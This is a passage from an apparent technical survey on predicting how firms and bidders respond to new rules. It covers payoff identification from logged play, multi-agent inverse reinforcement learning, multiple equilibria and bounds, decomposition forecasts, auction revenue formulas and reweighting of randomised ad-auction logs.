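Liu and Lin also examined how much variation a real log contains, using records of American Airlines' decisions about which US routes to fly from 2016 to 2019, with Southwest as the rival. The data cover 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes where both carriers appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the route-quarters, so the log contains little evidence of what American does when Southwest is absent.

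The state combines three levels of demand with whether each carrier was active in the previous quarter, giving 12 states and 48 unknown payoffs for American. Liu and Lin split the data into six groups by period and route distance to find differences in Southwest's behaviour. The resulting equations have rank 42, so they determine 42 independent combinations of the 48 payoffs.

But the data hardly measure some of those combinations. Liu and Lin took the rival-dependent combination that the data could measure best and calculated a 95% interval that allows for error in the estimated policies. The interval was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much information. The data also could not reject a model in which American's payoffs do not depend on Southwest.

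Southwest's behaviour may hardly have differed between the groups. In three of the five ways Liu and Lin divided the data, the differences were no larger than would be expected from sampling noise alone. The groups also differed in fuel prices and routes, so American's payoffs may have differed too, which would make the comparison less informative. The calculated rank does not reflect these problems. With 60 states, it was 192 out of 240 even though the typical combination of group and state contained no observations.

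### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. They call payoffs "rewards" and logged actions "demonstrations". They often work with simulated games whose true rewards they know, so they can check the rewards a method recovers against them.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) trains one neural network to imitate each agent and another to distinguish the imitation from the demonstrations. The second network's score contains a reward estimate and a separate term with the form of an h-shift, meant to absorb that ambiguity. The method assumes that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium in which agents make logit-style errors. In a game where one agent tries to reach a target and another tries to block it, the learned rewards had an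 average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with about 0.45 for an earlier imitation method. This comparison used the same game that produced the demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the rewards would predict behaviour in a changed game.

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how such predictions can fail. Their method holds the other agents' behaviour fixed and solves a single-agent problem for each agent. This is fast, but it recovers only what each action is worth against the behaviour in the log. They applied it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if both go straight, each loses 10. In the log, the first driver always swerved and the second always went straight. The method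 gave the first driver a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the second driver did. This fits the log perfectly. But if a new rule led the second driver to swerve, the first would do better to go straight, whereas the learned reward predicts that it would keep swerving.

They tested whether learned rewards carry over to new opponents in a first-price auction. They learned the first bidder's reward from an auction with three rivals, then lowered the rivals' average values by 1. The table shows the bidder's average payoff for each method of choosing its bids.

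| Basis for the bids | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| One estimated number, the bidder's average value | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Copying the old bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Flexible neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |

The estimate based on a single number carried over almost perfectly, because the rules of the auction supplied the rest of the payoff. The flexible reward did no better than copying, and the gap between them is small relative to the variation between runs, so the result is weak evidence that copying is better. Fu and colleagues suggest recording the same agent against different opponents, which is the variation in rival policies that Liu and Lin count.

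Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the whole set of rewards that fit a log of play. They show that when the log comes from one Nash equilibrium, some of those rewards can create equilibria the real game doesn't have. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of two hunters who can cooperate to catch a stag or hunt hares separately. If the log shows both always hunting stag, it fits payoffs that make stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, but it also fits payoffs with further equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare. An analyst who solved a new game with either set of payoffs could predict behaviour that no real hunter would choose.

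Agents who randomise produce more informative logs because they try every action. In simple simulated games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards learned from logit-style play were closer to the truth and created no new pure-strategy equilibria. In general, though, the analyst can recover only an agent's average reward over its opponents' actions. Even recovering that average requires two opponents who move the state in different ways but leave the agent's average reward the same. Recovering the reward itself requires a further assumption, such as that it is the sum of one part that depends on the agent's action and another that depends on the opponent's. This agrees with Liu and Lin, who require two transition laws only when payoffs are unrestricted.

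Later methods tend to guarantee less. Liao and colleagues extend their rank condition to games with changing states, where it must hold at every time step. When it doesn't, their method returns a set of rewards. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behaviour in recorded data, looks for one reward that makes the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, but that reward may not be the true one.

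### Randomising the rules

An analyst who can influence the rules can create useful variation instead of waiting for it. Random assignment makes payoffs the same on average across groups of markets, which was doubtful for the airline groups. Paying only the rival changes the rival's behaviour but not the agent's own payoffs, which creates an exclusion restriction by design. A large enough payment also moves rival policies far enough apart to measure its effect. Liu and Lin show that small random payments can identify the discount factor, which analysts usually have to assume.

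Because agents in the same market affect each other, the experimenter has to randomise whole markets. In the duopoly, a higher entry fee made a firm less likely to enter an empty market if its rival behaved as before, but more likely once both firms had adjusted. An experiment that raised the fee for single firms would therefore give the wrong sign for the effect of a citywide fee if their rivals didn't react. If the rivals did react, it would measure the effect of raising one firm's fee, which is a different policy from raising everyone's.

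Randomising whole markets has drawbacks too. Each market counts as roughly one observation, however many decisions it contains. Separate markets can still affect each other, since an airline could move planes from routes with a fee to routes without one. Firms that know a trial will end may also respond differently than they would to a permanent rule, as in Lucas's example of the temporary tax credit.

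If the experiment tests the proposed rule itself in enough separate markets, the analyst can measure its effect without inferring payoffs. Payoffs matter for rules that nobody has tried, and which of those rules' effects the analyst can predict depends on what the experiment varies. Liu and Lin point out that payments to one side do not amount to a second transition law, so such payments leave the h-shifts in place. The h-shifts don't affect the prediction if the new rule is another known payment, but to predict the effect of shorter licences, the experimenter would have to vary licence length. The experiment also has to reveal the payoffs of every firm that will respond, because one firm's payoffs don't show what its rivals will do.

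## What if the new rules allow several equilibria?

Even an analyst who knows every firm's payoffs may be unable to predict what each firm will do, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. The standard example is a market with room for only one firm.

Suppose two chains, A and B, each decide whether to open a shop in a town. A would earn 0.6 there on its own and B would earn 0.4, but each would earn 1 less if both opened. Each chain does best to open only if the other stays out, so either chain opening alone is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, A opens with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, which leaves each chain indifferent between opening and staying out. The town then gets no shop 24% of the time and two shops 24% of the time.

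Economists use the term "equilibrium selection rule" for whatever determines which equilibrium occurs. The rule might reflect custom or which chain announced its plans first, and knowing the payoffs isn't enough to identify it. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model that doesn't specify this rule incomplete, because for some payoffs it doesn't predict a unique outcome.

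Suppose the chains make this choice in many towns. Each chain's profit from opening alone is spread evenly between −1 and 2, independently of the other's. The chains know both profits, but the analyst sees only who opened. If we ignore equilibria in which the chains randomise, each cell below covers one-ninth of the towns.

| | B loses even alone | B profits only if alone | B profits either way |
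|---|---|---|---|
| A loses even alone | No shop | B | B |
| A profits only if alone | A | A or B | B |
| A profits either way | A | A | Both |

A is certain to be the only chain in three of the nine cells and may also be the only chain in the middle cell. The share of towns with only A is therefore between 3/9 and 4/9, depending on how equilibria are selected in the middle cell.

### Effects on payoffs and on predictions

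Suppose A opens in all the contested towns (the middle cell). The log then has no shop in 1/9 of towns, both chains in 1/9, only A in 4/9 and only B in 3/9. The analyst knows how widely profits are spread and that competition reduces both chains' profits by the same amount, but has to infer that amount and each chain's average profit. If the analyst assumes that a coin toss settles the contested towns, the analyst will attribute A's lead in the log to higher profits and estimate averages of 0.62 for A and 0.37 for B, when both are really 0.50.

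These errors affect predictions even when the new rules allow only one equilibrium. If the government bars A, B will open in the 67% of towns where it can profit alone, but the analyst predicts 62%.

Equilibrium selection matters even when the analyst knows the payoffs exactly. Suppose new rules require all shops to be in the town centre, where closer competition means a rival reduces each chain's profit by 2 instead of 1. Neither chain can then profit if both open a shop, and the share of contested towns rises from 1/9 to 4/9. A is certain to serve 2/9 of the towns and could serve up to 6/9, depending on which equilibrium occurs in the contested ones.

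The next table combines the two problems. Each of the first three rows applies one selection rule under both the old and new rules, and all three fit the log perfectly.

| Who opens in contested towns | Average profit alone, A and B | B's share of towns if A is barred | A's share under the town-centre rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 and 0.50 | 67% | 67% |
| Coin toss | 0.62 and 0.37 | 62% | 50% |
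| Always B | 0.71 and 0.23 | 58% | 36% |
| No assumption | 0.50 to 0.71 and 0.23 to 0.50 | 58% to 67% | 22% to 74% |

The last range is wider than the rows above it because selection under the new rules need not match selection under the old ones.

Some predictions don't depend on which equilibrium the chains play. Under the town-centre rule, every row implies that 1/9 of towns have no shop and 8/9 have exactly one, so the rows can differ only in which chain has the shop. Bresnahan and Reiss, and later Berry, used this idea in early studies of entry to predict the number of firms instead of their identities. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, point out that this approach fails when firms differ enough, because a market may have room for either one large firm or two small ones. It also fails if the chains randomise. With the true payoffs,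 up to 2/9 of towns could then have no shop under the new rule.

### Settling on one equilibrium

The simplest response is to choose one equilibrium and use it both to estimate payoffs and to predict what happens under the new rules. Canen and Song (2026), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, describe how Jia (2008) chose the equilibrium that was most profitable for a particular firm, then predicted the effect of a 10% increase in market size. This approach gives a single answer and is easy to compute. But if the choice is wrong, the estimated payoffs and the prediction can both be wrong, as in the first three rows of the table, even if the model fits the log well.

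Methods that estimate choice probabilities first, such as the one by Bajari, Hong and colleagues, rely on a similar assumption when they pool markets. Suppose the chains have private shocks and follow the logit model. In half the towns, A opens 85% of the time and B 4%, and in the other half the roles are reversed. In the pooled log, each chain opens about 45% of the time, so the analyst treats each as responding to a rival that opens 45% of the time, which neither chain ever faced. If opening alone is worth 2 on average, in units of τ, and a rival's opening reduces that value by 6, an analyst who knows the value of opening alone will estimate the reduction at about 5.

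An analyst can test whether the records come from more than one equilibrium. *Testing Equilibrium Multiplicity in Dynamic Games* applies such a test to data from a study of the US cement industry and rejects the assumption of a single equilibrium. Otsu, Pesendorfer and colleagues propose an estimation method that doesn't need this assumption.

Another response is to estimate the selection rule along with the payoffs, as Bajari, Hong and Ryan did in 2010. They gave the rule a form with unknown parameters and used the data to help estimate how often each kind of equilibrium occurs. This is more flexible than fixing the rule in advance, but it requires a log with variation that separates the effects of selection from those of payoffs. The log in the example lacks this, because the same frequencies could arise from A having higher payoffs or from selection favouring A. Data from towns where B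 almost never opens, such as those far from its warehouse, would help, but the estimates would still depend on the assumed form of the rule.

For small changes, the analyst can instead start from the equilibrium in the log and work out how it would shift. Aguirregabiria and Ho (2012) took this approach, which avoids searching for every equilibrium of the new game. The approach is reasonable for a small fee, but a larger change can eliminate the current equilibrium. The town-centre rule does this wherever both chains have shops. One of them has to leave, and the analyst can't tell which from the old equilibrium.

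All three responses assume that the way equilibria are selected survives the change of rules, as Canen and Song note.

### Allowing every equilibrium

Ciliberto and Tamer make no assumption about selection, which may differ from market to market. For any candidate payoffs θ and market characteristics X, they calculate two probabilities for each outcome y. The lower one, L, is the probability that y is the only equilibrium. The upper one, U, is the probability that y is an equilibrium at all. The payoffs are consistent with the log if

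L(y; θ, X) ≤ Pr(y | X) ≤ U(y; θ, X) for every y and X.

In the two-chain example, the true payoffs give L = 3/9 and U = 4/9 for the outcome in which only A opens. The logged frequency of 4/9 equals U, so it is within the bounds.

With more firms, L and U are too hard to work out by hand, so Ciliberto and Tamer simulate them. They repeatedly draw random profit shocks for a market and check every combination of entrants. If only one combination is an equilibrium, it counts toward both L and U for that outcome. If several are, each counts only toward its own U. They then search over candidate payoffs and keep those whose bounds contain the logged frequencies, allowing for sampling error. Because they check each outcome separately, they can keep some payoffs for which no single selection rule would produce all the frequencies at once.

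Ciliberto and Tamer applied this to 2,742 US airline markets in 2001, with American, Delta, United, Southwest and two groups of smaller carriers as the players. When the model allowed carriers' profit shocks to be correlated, 92% of markets had several equilibria that differed in which carriers served them, and 35% had equilibria that differed in how many carriers did. The observed outcome was among the predicted equilibria in only 34% of markets, so allowing several outcomes doesn't guarantee including the true one.

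They then predicted the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field, and reported how the upper bounds would change. An upper bound can rise even when the actual share falls. In the two-chain example, A has shops in 5/9 of towns under the old rules, which is also its upper bound at the true payoffs. The town-centre rule raises the upper bound to 6/9, but A's actual share could fall to 2/9.

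Leaving equilibrium selection open takes a lot of computing. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) cites a study of exporters in which estimation with Ciliberto and Tamer's algorithm took a week. The resulting range of predictions may also be too wide to guide a decision. *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (2019) notes that different equilibria often yield contradictory predictions. It proposes keeping only the payoffs whose predictions change least when selection changes slightly. This narrows the range, but stable predictions aren't necessarily more accurate.

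### From a set of payoffs to a set of predictions

When an analyst has a set of possible payoffs, each candidate in the set may allow several outcomes under the new rules. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, provide a general way to account for uncertainty about both the payoffs and the equilibrium. For each candidate, they draw profit shocks, find all the equilibria of the new game for each draw, and record the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest. They average the lows and the highs separately over the draws, then take the lowest average low and the highest average high across all candidates.

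The equilibria may include randomised ones, which are sometimes the only ones. Suppose A wants to enter only if B is out, B only if C is out, and C only if A is out. If A enters, C stays out, so B enters and A should have stayed out. If A stays out, C enters, so B stays out and A should have entered. No combination of definite choices is stable. Chesher and Rosen (2020), in *Econometric Modeling of Interdependent Discrete Choice with Applications to Market Structure*, call a model incoherent if it predicts no outcome for some values.

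Kline and Tamer avoid this problem by using correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each firm and no firm gains by choosing a different one. Every mixture of Nash equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and a linear program can find the extreme predictions across all correlated equilibria.

They tested the method on US air routes in late 2023, treating low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as the second. The table gives the estimated percentage of smaller markets with each outcome.

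| Rules | No carrier | Low-cost carriers present | Other airlines present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in the data | 16.1 | 43.5 | 79.9 |
| Unchanged | 6.2 to 25.9 | 34.8 to 61.0 | 61.3 to 89.3 |
| Low-cost carriers barred | 9.3 to 34.7 | 0 | 65.3 to 90.7 |
| Other airlines barred | 23.6 to 64.0 | 36.0 to 76.4 | 0 |
| Entry more profitable for low-cost carriers | 3.0 to 17.4 | 58.1 to 84.5 | 58.7 to 88.9 |

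The second row gives predictions for the current rules, under which outcomes are already observed. Its ranges are still up to 28 points wide, which shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the model rather than the policy. Even with this uncertainty, barring the other airlines would leave more markets without service than the 16.1% observed, whereas barring low-cost carriers might not.

### Bounding the prediction directly

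Kline and Tamer's method estimates payoffs first and then makes predictions, and it needs a full description of how the shocks are distributed. Recent work combines the two steps and can use weaker assumptions.

In *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, Lixiong Li treats the prediction as one more unknown in the original model. Each town has an observed outcome under the old rules, unobserved profits, and an unobserved outcome under the new rules. Given the town's profits, the observed outcome must be an equilibrium of the old game and the unobserved outcome must be an equilibrium of the new one. The bounds contain every value of the prediction, such as "A serves 30% of towns", that some distribution of profits and new outcomes can produce while satisfying these conditions.

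For the town-centre rule, we can work out the possible outcomes by hand, without assuming anything about how profits are distributed. If only A has a shop in a town, A must be profitable there without B, so the town won't become empty. A alone remains an equilibrium, but B alone could be one too, so every such town might switch to B. Likewise, every town with only B might switch to A. Towns with both chains could end up with either one, and empty towns stay empty. A could therefore serve anywhere from none of the towns to 8/9 of them.

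| Assumptions | A's share under the town-centre rule |
|---|---|
| None about profits or selection | 0% to 89% |
| Shape of the profit distribution known | 22% to 74% |
| Distribution of profits known exactly | 22% to 67% |
| No change of equilibrium unless the old one disappears | 44% to 56% |

The last row requires no assumption about the shape of the profit distribution, but it gives the narrowest range. A keeps the 4/9 of towns that it serves alone, B keeps its 3/9, and only the 1/9 with both chains is uncertain. Li mentions this kind of restriction as an option. It is plausible where closing a shop is costly, but much less so if the chains reconsider every location after the change.

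The same approach covers mergers and new competitors. For a merger, the analyst might assume that the combined firm inherits the better of the two firms' profit shocks in each market. The log contains no information about a new competitor's profit shock, so the analyst has to add an assumption, for instance that the shock's median is zero. Predictions about profits need particular care because a firm's presence in a market implies that it isn't losing money, but implies no upper limit on what it earns. Li extends the mathematics to cases without such a limit, which earlier results excluded.

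*Counterfactual Identification and Latent Space Enumeration in Discrete Outcome Models* (Gu, Russell and Stringham, 2025) shows that the analyst can cover the infinitely many possible distributions of profits by checking a finite number of cases, provided market characteristics take only a limited number of values. In the town-centre example, it matters only which of four ranges contains the profit each chain would make alone: below 0, between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, or above 2. With two chains, this makes 16 combinations. For given payoff parameters, a linear program can find the lowest and highest predictions by varying the probabilities of these combinations while matching the log. The analyst can add further assumptions as constraints.

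### Choosing one number within the bounds

Someone who has to set a budget may need a single figure. *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games* (Jun and Pinkse, 2020) compares several ways of choosing one, including the midpoint of the bounds, an average based on a prior distribution, and maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow.

Midpoints can be inconsistent with one another. If three identical chains compete for a town with room for one, each chain's probability of being the one that opens could be anything from 0 to 1. The three midpoints are each 1/2, so they add up to 3/2, although the probabilities must sum to 1. Maximum entropy gives each chain 1/3. In an earlier summary of the work, Jun and Pinkse (2016) called maximum entropy "the least of several evils". With known payoffs in the two-chain example, it splits the contested towns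 evenly and predicts that A will serve 44% of all towns under the new rule. But that figure depends on the decision to treat the equilibria evenly, and 30% or 60% would be just as consistent with the log.

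## Can some rule changes be predicted without recovering payoffs?

Analysts usually want payoffs only to make a prediction, and some predictions can be made without them. Marschak argued in 1953 that a given decision may need only part of a model, so an analyst should start from the decision and estimate only what it requires. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this Marschak's maxim. In the earlier example, doubling the vendor's payoffs left the inspector's behaviour unchanged whatever those payoffs were, so an analyst could predict that behaviour without knowing them.

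### Towns that already have the new rule

Suppose that half the towns in the two-chain example charge each shop a licence fee of 0.5 and the other half charge nothing. As before, each chain's profit from opening alone is spread evenly between −1 and 2 before any fee, a rival reduces it by 1, and A opens in all the contested towns. A then has a shop in 56% of the towns without a fee and 44% of the towns with one. If the state abolishes the fee, the analyst can use the share in the towns without a fee to predict, correctly, that A will open in 56% of all towns. This doesn't require knowing the chains' profits, the cost of competition or who wins the contested towns.

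Labour economists call this kind of forecast a decomposition and have long used it to predict, for example, how a different minimum wage would change the distribution of wages. It is harder to justify in a game because a rule change can give agents a reason to abandon their old strategies. In a version of their paper dated November 2026, Canen and Song give conditions under which the forecast equals the equilibrium prediction.

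Let X be the characteristics of a town that the analyst observes, including the fee, and let f(X) be their values after the policy. Let Y be 1 if A opens and 0 otherwise. The analyst estimates from the log how often A opens at each value of X,

m(x) = E[Y | X = x],

and predicts that after the policy A will open with probability

E[m(f(X))].

In the example, f sets every fee to zero, so the prediction is m(0), or 56%.

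This works only if f(X) takes values that are already in the log and the policy changes something that all the agents can see. Suppose A opens only in the 30% of towns where its costs are low, and B can't observe A's costs. B would earn 0.4 alone and lose 0.6 against A, so it expects 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1 and opens everywhere. The log therefore shows B opening alongside low-cost rivals. If a well-publicised subsidy then lowers A's costs in every town, the formula predicts that B will keep opening, but B now expects to lose 0.6 and stays out. For the same reason, the public variable must not change what an agent infers about its rivals' private information.

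The fee also has to be unrelated to anything the analyst can't see that affects shops' decisions. If towns with keen shoppers tend to charge fees, fees will appear in the log to discourage shops less than they really do. Comparing towns with the same income or population solves this only if those characteristics explain why towns with keen shoppers tend to charge fees.

If the game has a unique equilibrium, no further condition is needed. Otherwise, equilibrium selection must stay the same wherever the possible equilibrium actions stay the same. For example, a town where the fee has just been removed and either chain could profit alone has the same two equilibria as a town with the same profits that never had a fee. A must be as likely to win the first town as the second, but the analyst doesn't have to know how likely that is. If a coin toss had settled the contested towns, the log would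 have shown A in 50% of fee-free towns and 39% of the others, and the formula would again have given the right answer. But if the chains' custom changed with the policy, so that B now won every contested town, A would open in only 44% of towns instead of the predicted 56%.

Canen and Song defend the condition by arguing that a game's only predictions are its sets of equilibrium actions, so any other change must come from outside the game. They consider the condition reasonable for small policy changes. But a reform can itself change the custom, for example if the chains learn of each other's plans at a public hearing about the fee.

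The method is also easy to compute because the analyst never has to find an equilibrium. But it needs data on every competitor, because a rival's characteristics affect whether the rival enters and therefore whether the firm does. Canen and Song's main application covered four airlines, so they started with 16 variables, too many for their more flexible estimator to work well. There, they predicted the effects of repealing the Wright Amendment, which the method can handle because many markets had never been subject to the amendment. In a second application, they predicted that if Southwest's cost of serving a market fell, other airlines would enter less often on average. The decline would come mainly from small markets, and entry into large markets would hardly change.

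### Values outside the log

Suppose the state instead raises the fee by 0.5 everywhere. Half the towns go from no fee to a fee of 0.5, which the log covers. The other half go from 0.5 to 1, a fee no town has ever charged. A will open in 44% of the first group, which is 22% of all towns. In the second group it could open nowhere or everywhere, so the predicted share of all towns is between 22% and 72%. The true share is 39%.

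In general, let Δ be the share of cases that the policy moves outside the observed range, and let R be the average of m(f(X)) when those cases count as zero. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

R ≤ prediction ≤ R + Δ.

Without further assumptions, the analyst can't narrow these bounds. Canen and Song show that two games can fit the log equally well and differ only in payoffs at values nobody has seen, yet give results at opposite ends of the range. For the vendor's fine, which nobody had ever paid, Δ is 1 and the bounds run from 0 to 1.

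Canen and Song tested the bounds in simulations of two firms deciding whether to enter a market, with a policy that makes entry more profitable for both. Before the policy, a coin toss decides which firm enters each contested market. If this continues after the policy, the true entry rate lies within the bounds however large the policy is. If firm 1 instead wins every contested market after the policy, the true rate can fall outside the bounds, especially when the policy is small. About 10% of markets are contested in the baseline simulation, so the change in selection alone raises firm 1's entry rate by about five percentage points, and the bounds for a small policy are too narrow to include this increase. A larger policy moves more markets outside the observed range, which widens the bounds, often by enough to include the true rate.

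The error stayed below three percentage points when the change in selection was milder and few markets were contested. The selection condition is most believable for small policies, but if it fails, the bounds also offer the least protection in those cases.

### Reserve prices, bans and new formats

The same reasoning applies to the reserve price in a first-price auction with private values. Suppose the seller in the running example has sometimes used a reserve of 1/2 and sometimes none. To predict revenue if every auction had the reserve, the analyst averages revenue from the past auctions that did. This gives 5/12 without converting bids into values. If the items vary, the analyst compares auctions whose recorded characteristics match, and can estimate the whole distribution of revenue. Under standard assumptions, there is only one equilibrium in which all bidders use the same increasing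 strategy, so equilibrium selection isn't a concern.

The bidders must know the reserve, so auctions with secret reserves don't qualify. The comparison is also misleading if the seller sets higher reserves on better items and the log doesn't record quality, since those auctions would have earned more anyway. A seller who wants to try a higher reserve than any in the log gets only bounds. Canen and Song note that Haile and Tamer's results for timber suggest reserves beyond those in the data.

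The result does not cover changes to who takes part or which actions are available, because the records contain no cases of agents playing the new game. Suppose the government bars A from every town in the original example, which has no fees. B would then open in 67% of towns. An estimate based on the towns that A already avoids would be too high, at 75%, because B's strength keeps A out of some of them. If some towns had already barred A for unrelated reasons, the analyst could use those instead, since a ban works like a prohibitive fee.

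Mergers raise the same problem, and so does abolishing a welfare programme, one of Canen and Song's examples. The share of women who enrolled in the past doesn't show what those women will do once they can't enrol. A new auction format changes what each bid means, so the old relation between reserve prices and bids no longer applies, and records of first-price auctions contain no second-price bids to average.

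### Revenue directly from bids

For some changes of auction format, theory can substitute for records of play under the new format. In *Mechanism Redesign*, Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2017) estimate a new auction's revenue as a weighted sum of the ordered bids from the old one. In the auctions they consider, the highest bidder gets the best position, the next highest gets the second best, and so on. Each bidder pays its own bid, either only for what it receives (first-price) or whether or not it wins anything (all-pay).

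Suppose two advertisers compete for two slots on a web page. The upper slot brings one click on average and the lower slot half a click, and each advertiser pays its bid for every click. Their values per click are uniform on [0, 1]. In equilibrium, an advertiser with value v bids v²/(2(1 + v)), and the site earns 1/6 per page. Removing the lower slot would raise revenue to 1/3, because the game would become an ordinary first-price auction and the advertisers would bid more once losing meant getting no clicks. Replaying the logged bids without the lower slot gives revenue of about 0.14, which wrongly predicts a loss.

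Let q be the rank of a bid, from 0 for the lowest in the log to 1 for the highest, and let b(q) and v(q) be the bid and the value at that rank. The usual inversion of bids into values gives

v(q) = b(q) + (1 + q) b′(q).

The slope b′(q) is hard to estimate from a finite log, because the answer depends on how much the analyst smooths the data. However, the site needs only the total revenue. If it offered one advertiser a click at a price of v(q), the advertiser would accept with probability 1 − q, so the site would earn (1 − q)v(q) on average. In equilibrium, the one-slot auction earns the average of this amount over all q from each advertiser. Substituting the formula for v(q) and integrating by parts removes the slope:

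∫(1 − q) v(q) dq = ∫(1 + q) b(q) dq.

The analyst therefore multiplies each bid by 1 plus its rank and takes the average. The lowest bid has a weight of 1, the median bid 1.5 and the highest bid 2. The result is 1/6 per advertiser, or 1/3 in total, which is the correct answer. Other pairs of formats have different weights, some of them negative, but the weights never depend on how values are distributed.

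For all-pay auctions with n bidders and values between 0 and 1, Chawla and colleagues prove that N logged bids are enough to estimate revenue per bidder with an average error of at most

16n² ln N / √N.

This result holds for any two formats in the family and any distribution of values. The error shrinks almost as fast as in an ordinary average, but the bound is too loose to be useful for planning. For two bidders and a million bids, it allows an error of 0.88. In simulations where 0.1% of the logged auctions used the new format, the average error with four bidders and only 1,000 bids was between about 0.002 and 0.012.

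Predictions are harder when the formats are very different. If an auction has prizes for all but one of its bidders, only those with the lowest values are really competing, and bidders with high values all bid almost the same amount. We can then learn little from their bids about how hard they would compete for a single prize. The formula therefore puts enormous weights on a few extreme bids. Chawla and colleagues limit the effect of these weights by replacing the lowest bids with zero and the highest with the maximum observed bid. In a simulation with five bidders and 100,000 bids, the error was more than 10,000 times as large without this correction.

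The method also corrects the misleading results of a common kind of experiment. A site might test the one-slot page on 1% of its traffic without telling advertisers which auctions are part of the test. Advertisers would then submit one bid for the whole mixture, in which almost all auctions still have two slots. The test pages would earn about 0.14 and the ordinary ones about 0.17, so the site would reject a change that would have doubled its revenue. Chawla and colleagues use all the bids, treat them as an equilibrium of the mixture, and calculate what each format would earn on its own. When a share ε of auctions uses the new format, their error bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, because the ordinary pages also provide information. In an ideal experiment with separate bids for each format, the error would grow with the square root of 1/ε.

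An analyst who uses this method doesn't estimate values, but still assumes that bids are best responses in both auctions, that bidders care only about average profit, and that their values are private and independent. If the advertisers habitually bid 20% more than the equilibrium amount, the predicted revenue is also 20% higher, at 0.40. That prediction is right only if they also overbid by 20% in the one-slot auction.

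The family of formats excludes auctions with reserve prices, because bidders whom a reserve has shut out can't be told apart by their bids. The method also can't be applied directly to the generalised second-price auctions that search engines have used, even though search advertising motivated the work.

### Reweighting randomised logs

A platform that varies a rule at random can predict the effects of other settings without a theory of bidding. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) did this in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* with the reserve prices for the prominent ads above Bing's search results. They multiplied the reserves on 22 million result pages over five weeks by a random number that averaged 1 and was usually between 0.52 and 1.74.

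To predict the effect of different reserves, they weighted each logged page by the probability of its multiplier under the new settings divided by the probability of that multiplier under the old ones. As a simpler example, suppose half the pages had a low reserve and received 10 clicks per hundred pages, and the other half had a high reserve and received 6. To predict clicks if 80% of pages had the low reserve, the analyst weights the low-reserve pages by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is 9.2 clicks per hundred pages.

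Analysts can answer many questions from one log this way, including what would happen if reserves depended on the search query. The estimates become unreliable for reserves that the experiment seldom tried, because a few pages then have most of the total weight. Bottou and colleagues drop the pages with the largest weights and widen the interval by the most those pages could have contributed, much as Canen and Song do for values outside the log. They also ran a separate set of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the number of ads, the clicks and the revenue on those pages closely matched the predictions.

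That success doesn't show what a permanent change would do. Bing assigned each page view to a setting without regard to the user, and an advertiser's bid applied across all the settings, so neither users nor advertisers could respond to a particular setting. Bottou and colleagues state this assumption and call it isolation. For the page with two slots, reweighting data from a random test would reproduce the misleading figure of 0.14.

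Without the isolation assumption for advertisers, the analyst again has to estimate payoffs. The analyst infers what a click is worth to an advertiser from the extra cost and extra clicks that a slightly higher bid would bring, as in Athey and Nekipelov's work on advertising slots.

The platform can't randomise bids to measure these quantities, because advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they made. It can instead randomise its estimates of how likely each ad is to be clicked. The platform ranks ads by the bid multiplied by this estimate, so changing the estimate affects the ranking in the same way as changing the bid. From these measurements, the analyst works out how all the bids must shift after a small rule change so that no advertiser has a reason to change its bid further. Suppose a slightly higher reserve would raise revenue by 0.3% if bids stayed the same, but the resulting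 changes in bids would lower it by 0.4%. The higher reserve would then reduce revenue by 0.1%, although reweighting the log indicated a gain.

This calculation applies only to small changes and to advertisers whose ads appear often enough to measure. It leaves out firms that might start bidding, and it gives only a lower limit on how much a click is worth to advertisers who bid extremely high to win every slot. Bottou and colleagues describe how to extend it to users' reactions, but had not carried out the full analysis.

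### Diagrams of who responds to what

Whether an analyst can reuse logged behaviour depends on whose strategies the new rule will change. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents this with causal games, diagrams whose arrows show how events, decisions and payoffs influence one another. A mechanised game extends the diagram with a node for each agent's strategy and each rule that determines an outcome or a payoff. An arrow into a strategy node means the agent may need to consider the arrow's source when choosing a strategy.

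In the game between the vendor and the inspector, the fine changes the rule that sets the vendor's payoff. An arrow leads from that rule to the vendor's strategy, and arrows run both ways between the vendor's strategy and the inspector's. The fine can therefore change what the inspector does, even though the inspector never pays it.

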